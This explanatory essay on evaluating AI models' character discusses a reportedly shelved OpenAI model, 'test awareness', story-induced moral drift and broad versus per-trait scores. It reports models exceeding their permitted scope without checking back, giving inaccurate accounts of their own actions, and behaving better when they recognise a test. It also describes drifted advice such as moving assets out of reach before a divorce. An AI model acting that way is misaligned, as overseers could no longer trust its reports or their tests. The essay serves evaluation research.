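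### A model shelved for particular failings

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra relied on narrower judgements. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back and, in some internal tests, gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, named staying within scope and communicating honestly about its work as the areas where the model fell short.

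NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model showed less "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard, but that this did not make up for its failings. So OpenAI seems to have required a minimum standard on each of several behaviours, which can give a different result from averaging them. Suppose a model scores 9 out of 10 for persistence, 6 for honest reporting and 6 for staying within scope, and its predecessor scored 5, 7 and 7. The new model has the higher average, 7 compared with 6.3, but fails if the minimum for honest reporting is 7.

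Behaviours can still conflict when they are judged by separate standards. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An assistant that asked permission at every difficulty would stay within its authority but be of little use. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for persistence, even if they never calculate a total.

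These reports support claims about two kinds of conduct in OpenAI's internal tests. They omit the failure rates, so readers cannot tell how far the model fell short. Readers can accept the reports without judging the model's character as a whole.

### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A language model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test, just as job applicants exaggerate their honesty. Researchers use the terms "test awareness" and "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

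Test awareness is not the same as faking. An honest pharmacist who notices a hidden camera goes on reporting her errors as before. The question is whether the model's behaviour depends on whether it treats the situation as a test, and a simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose a model treats 80% of test prompts as tests, and lies in response to 1% of those but 10% of the others. The measured rate of lying is

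.80 × 1% + .20 × 10% = 2.8%

If the model treats only 5% of real requests as tests, it will lie in response to about 9.6% of real requests (.05 × 1% + .95 × 10%). More test prompts would measure the 2.8% more precisely but would not bring it closer to 9.6%.

Researchers often look for test awareness in a model's written reasoning, such as statements that a situation seems artificial. Sonnet 5 made such statements significantly more often than its predecessor. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model's awareness of tests, and its reasoning about how it would be graded, did not always appear in the text. Counting explicit statements can therefore miss test awareness, and it can also overstate it. For Mythos Preview, test awareness rose by about 30% compared with an earlier model, but *Automated Behavioral Audit* attributes this more to how the model phrased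 its refusals than to a change in its reasoning.

Different measures may disagree about whether awareness of being tested is rising. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on the Opus 4.8 card, notes that the model mentioned being tested more often than recent models did, while the Petri results suggested the opposite. Anthropic apparently believed the Petri result was wrong.

Comparing a model's conduct in tests it mentions recognising with its conduct in other tests would not isolate the effect of awareness, because the tests it recognises are probably less realistic and the others would include some it recognised without saying so. Anglim and colleagues made a better comparison by following up job applicants when no job was at stake. The nearest equivalent for a model would be its conduct in real use. Developers could use its logs to check everyday behaviour, such as whether it reports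 its own actions accurately. Serious temptations are rarer in real use, so developers still depend on realistic tests for those.

### Drift after a long series of stories

Most tests are short, but an assistant may talk to someone for hours. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, tested whether reading many unpleasant stories changes a model's moral judgements. They wrote 100 stories about homicides, adapted from real cases, and 200 about everyday wrongs, such as lying, invading someone's privacy or mistreating vulnerable people. Ten models answered a standard set of questions about moral scenarios, with and without reading stories first.

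Yu and colleagues report average falls in accuracy of 12% to 31%. After the homicide stories, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 49%, and that of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 53% to 39%. The extra errors were mostly on morally ambiguous questions and questions about vulnerable people. The same stories had a larger effect when told in the first person than in the third.

Some models became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, while others began to condemn harmless acts. The drops in accuracy therefore do not mean that every model became more immoral, and a model that condemns everything may not be dangerous, even if it is tiresome to use.

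Yu and colleagues also tested whether stories changed the advice a model gave. Before any stories, a model told a bullied student to talk to someone they trusted. After stories about bullying that nobody stopped, it advised the student not to expect help and to become emotionally detached. In a divorce example, the advice was at first about fair division, but after stories about cheated spouses it included moving assets out of reach before negotiations. The researchers do not say how often such changes occurred.

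The study's main weakness is that it compared answers given after negative stories only with answers given after no stories, so any long and irrelevant text might have lowered the models' accuracy. Neutral stories of similar length, about gardening for example, would have been a useful control. The questions also test moral judgement, not conduct. Several of the models were small or fairly old by 2026, and some that appear in the discussion of results are missing from the list of models tested. The study is a good reason to include long conversations in tests, but its figures are not a reliable guide to how far current models drift.

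This drift also differs from emergent misalignment, which results from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the effect is present in every later conversation. Stories change only the text the model is responding to, so their effect should not carry over to a new conversation without them. In Fleeson's terms, the stories alter a momentary state, although a model whose states are easily altered would have a less dependable trait. Ruth's hospital could reduce the problem by starting a new conversation for each shift.

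### One verdict or several

The best argument for judging a model's character as a whole is that nobody can test everything it will do. Anyone who uses a model relies on some assumption about how it will behave in new situations, and a general disposition to behave well would justify that assumption. Emergent misalignment gives the argument some support, because a fault in one area can accompany faults in areas nobody thought to test. If the pharmacy assistant began to falsify stock records after an update, the hospital should worry that its other behaviour had changed too.

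A broad measure can also warn of problems with little testing. Across Domingues and colleagues' 104 fine-tuned models, the rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight original questions correlated at .84 with the average shift on the eight behaviours. Some decisions also concern the whole model, since a hospital that installs one gets its sycophancy along with its honesty.

The argument for reporting traits separately is that models with the same overall score can differ in ways that matter to their users. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models' shifts differed by more than .20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. The overall rate explained the least variation in deception, the trait the pharmacy cares about most. It explained only 28% of that variation, compared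 with 79% of the variation in hostility to humans.

Separate results also let developers see what to fix and let users apply their own priorities. A hospital might insist on accurate reports and tolerate some flattery, while a company that offers an AI companion to lonely people might worry more about flattery. Neither would have to accept the developer's weighting of the results, which is as open to dispute for a model as for a person.

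Separate reporting seems the better default, with a broad score added as a warning. A bad broad score justifies further investigation, but a good one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. For example, the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, yet their shift in discrimination averaged 0.18.
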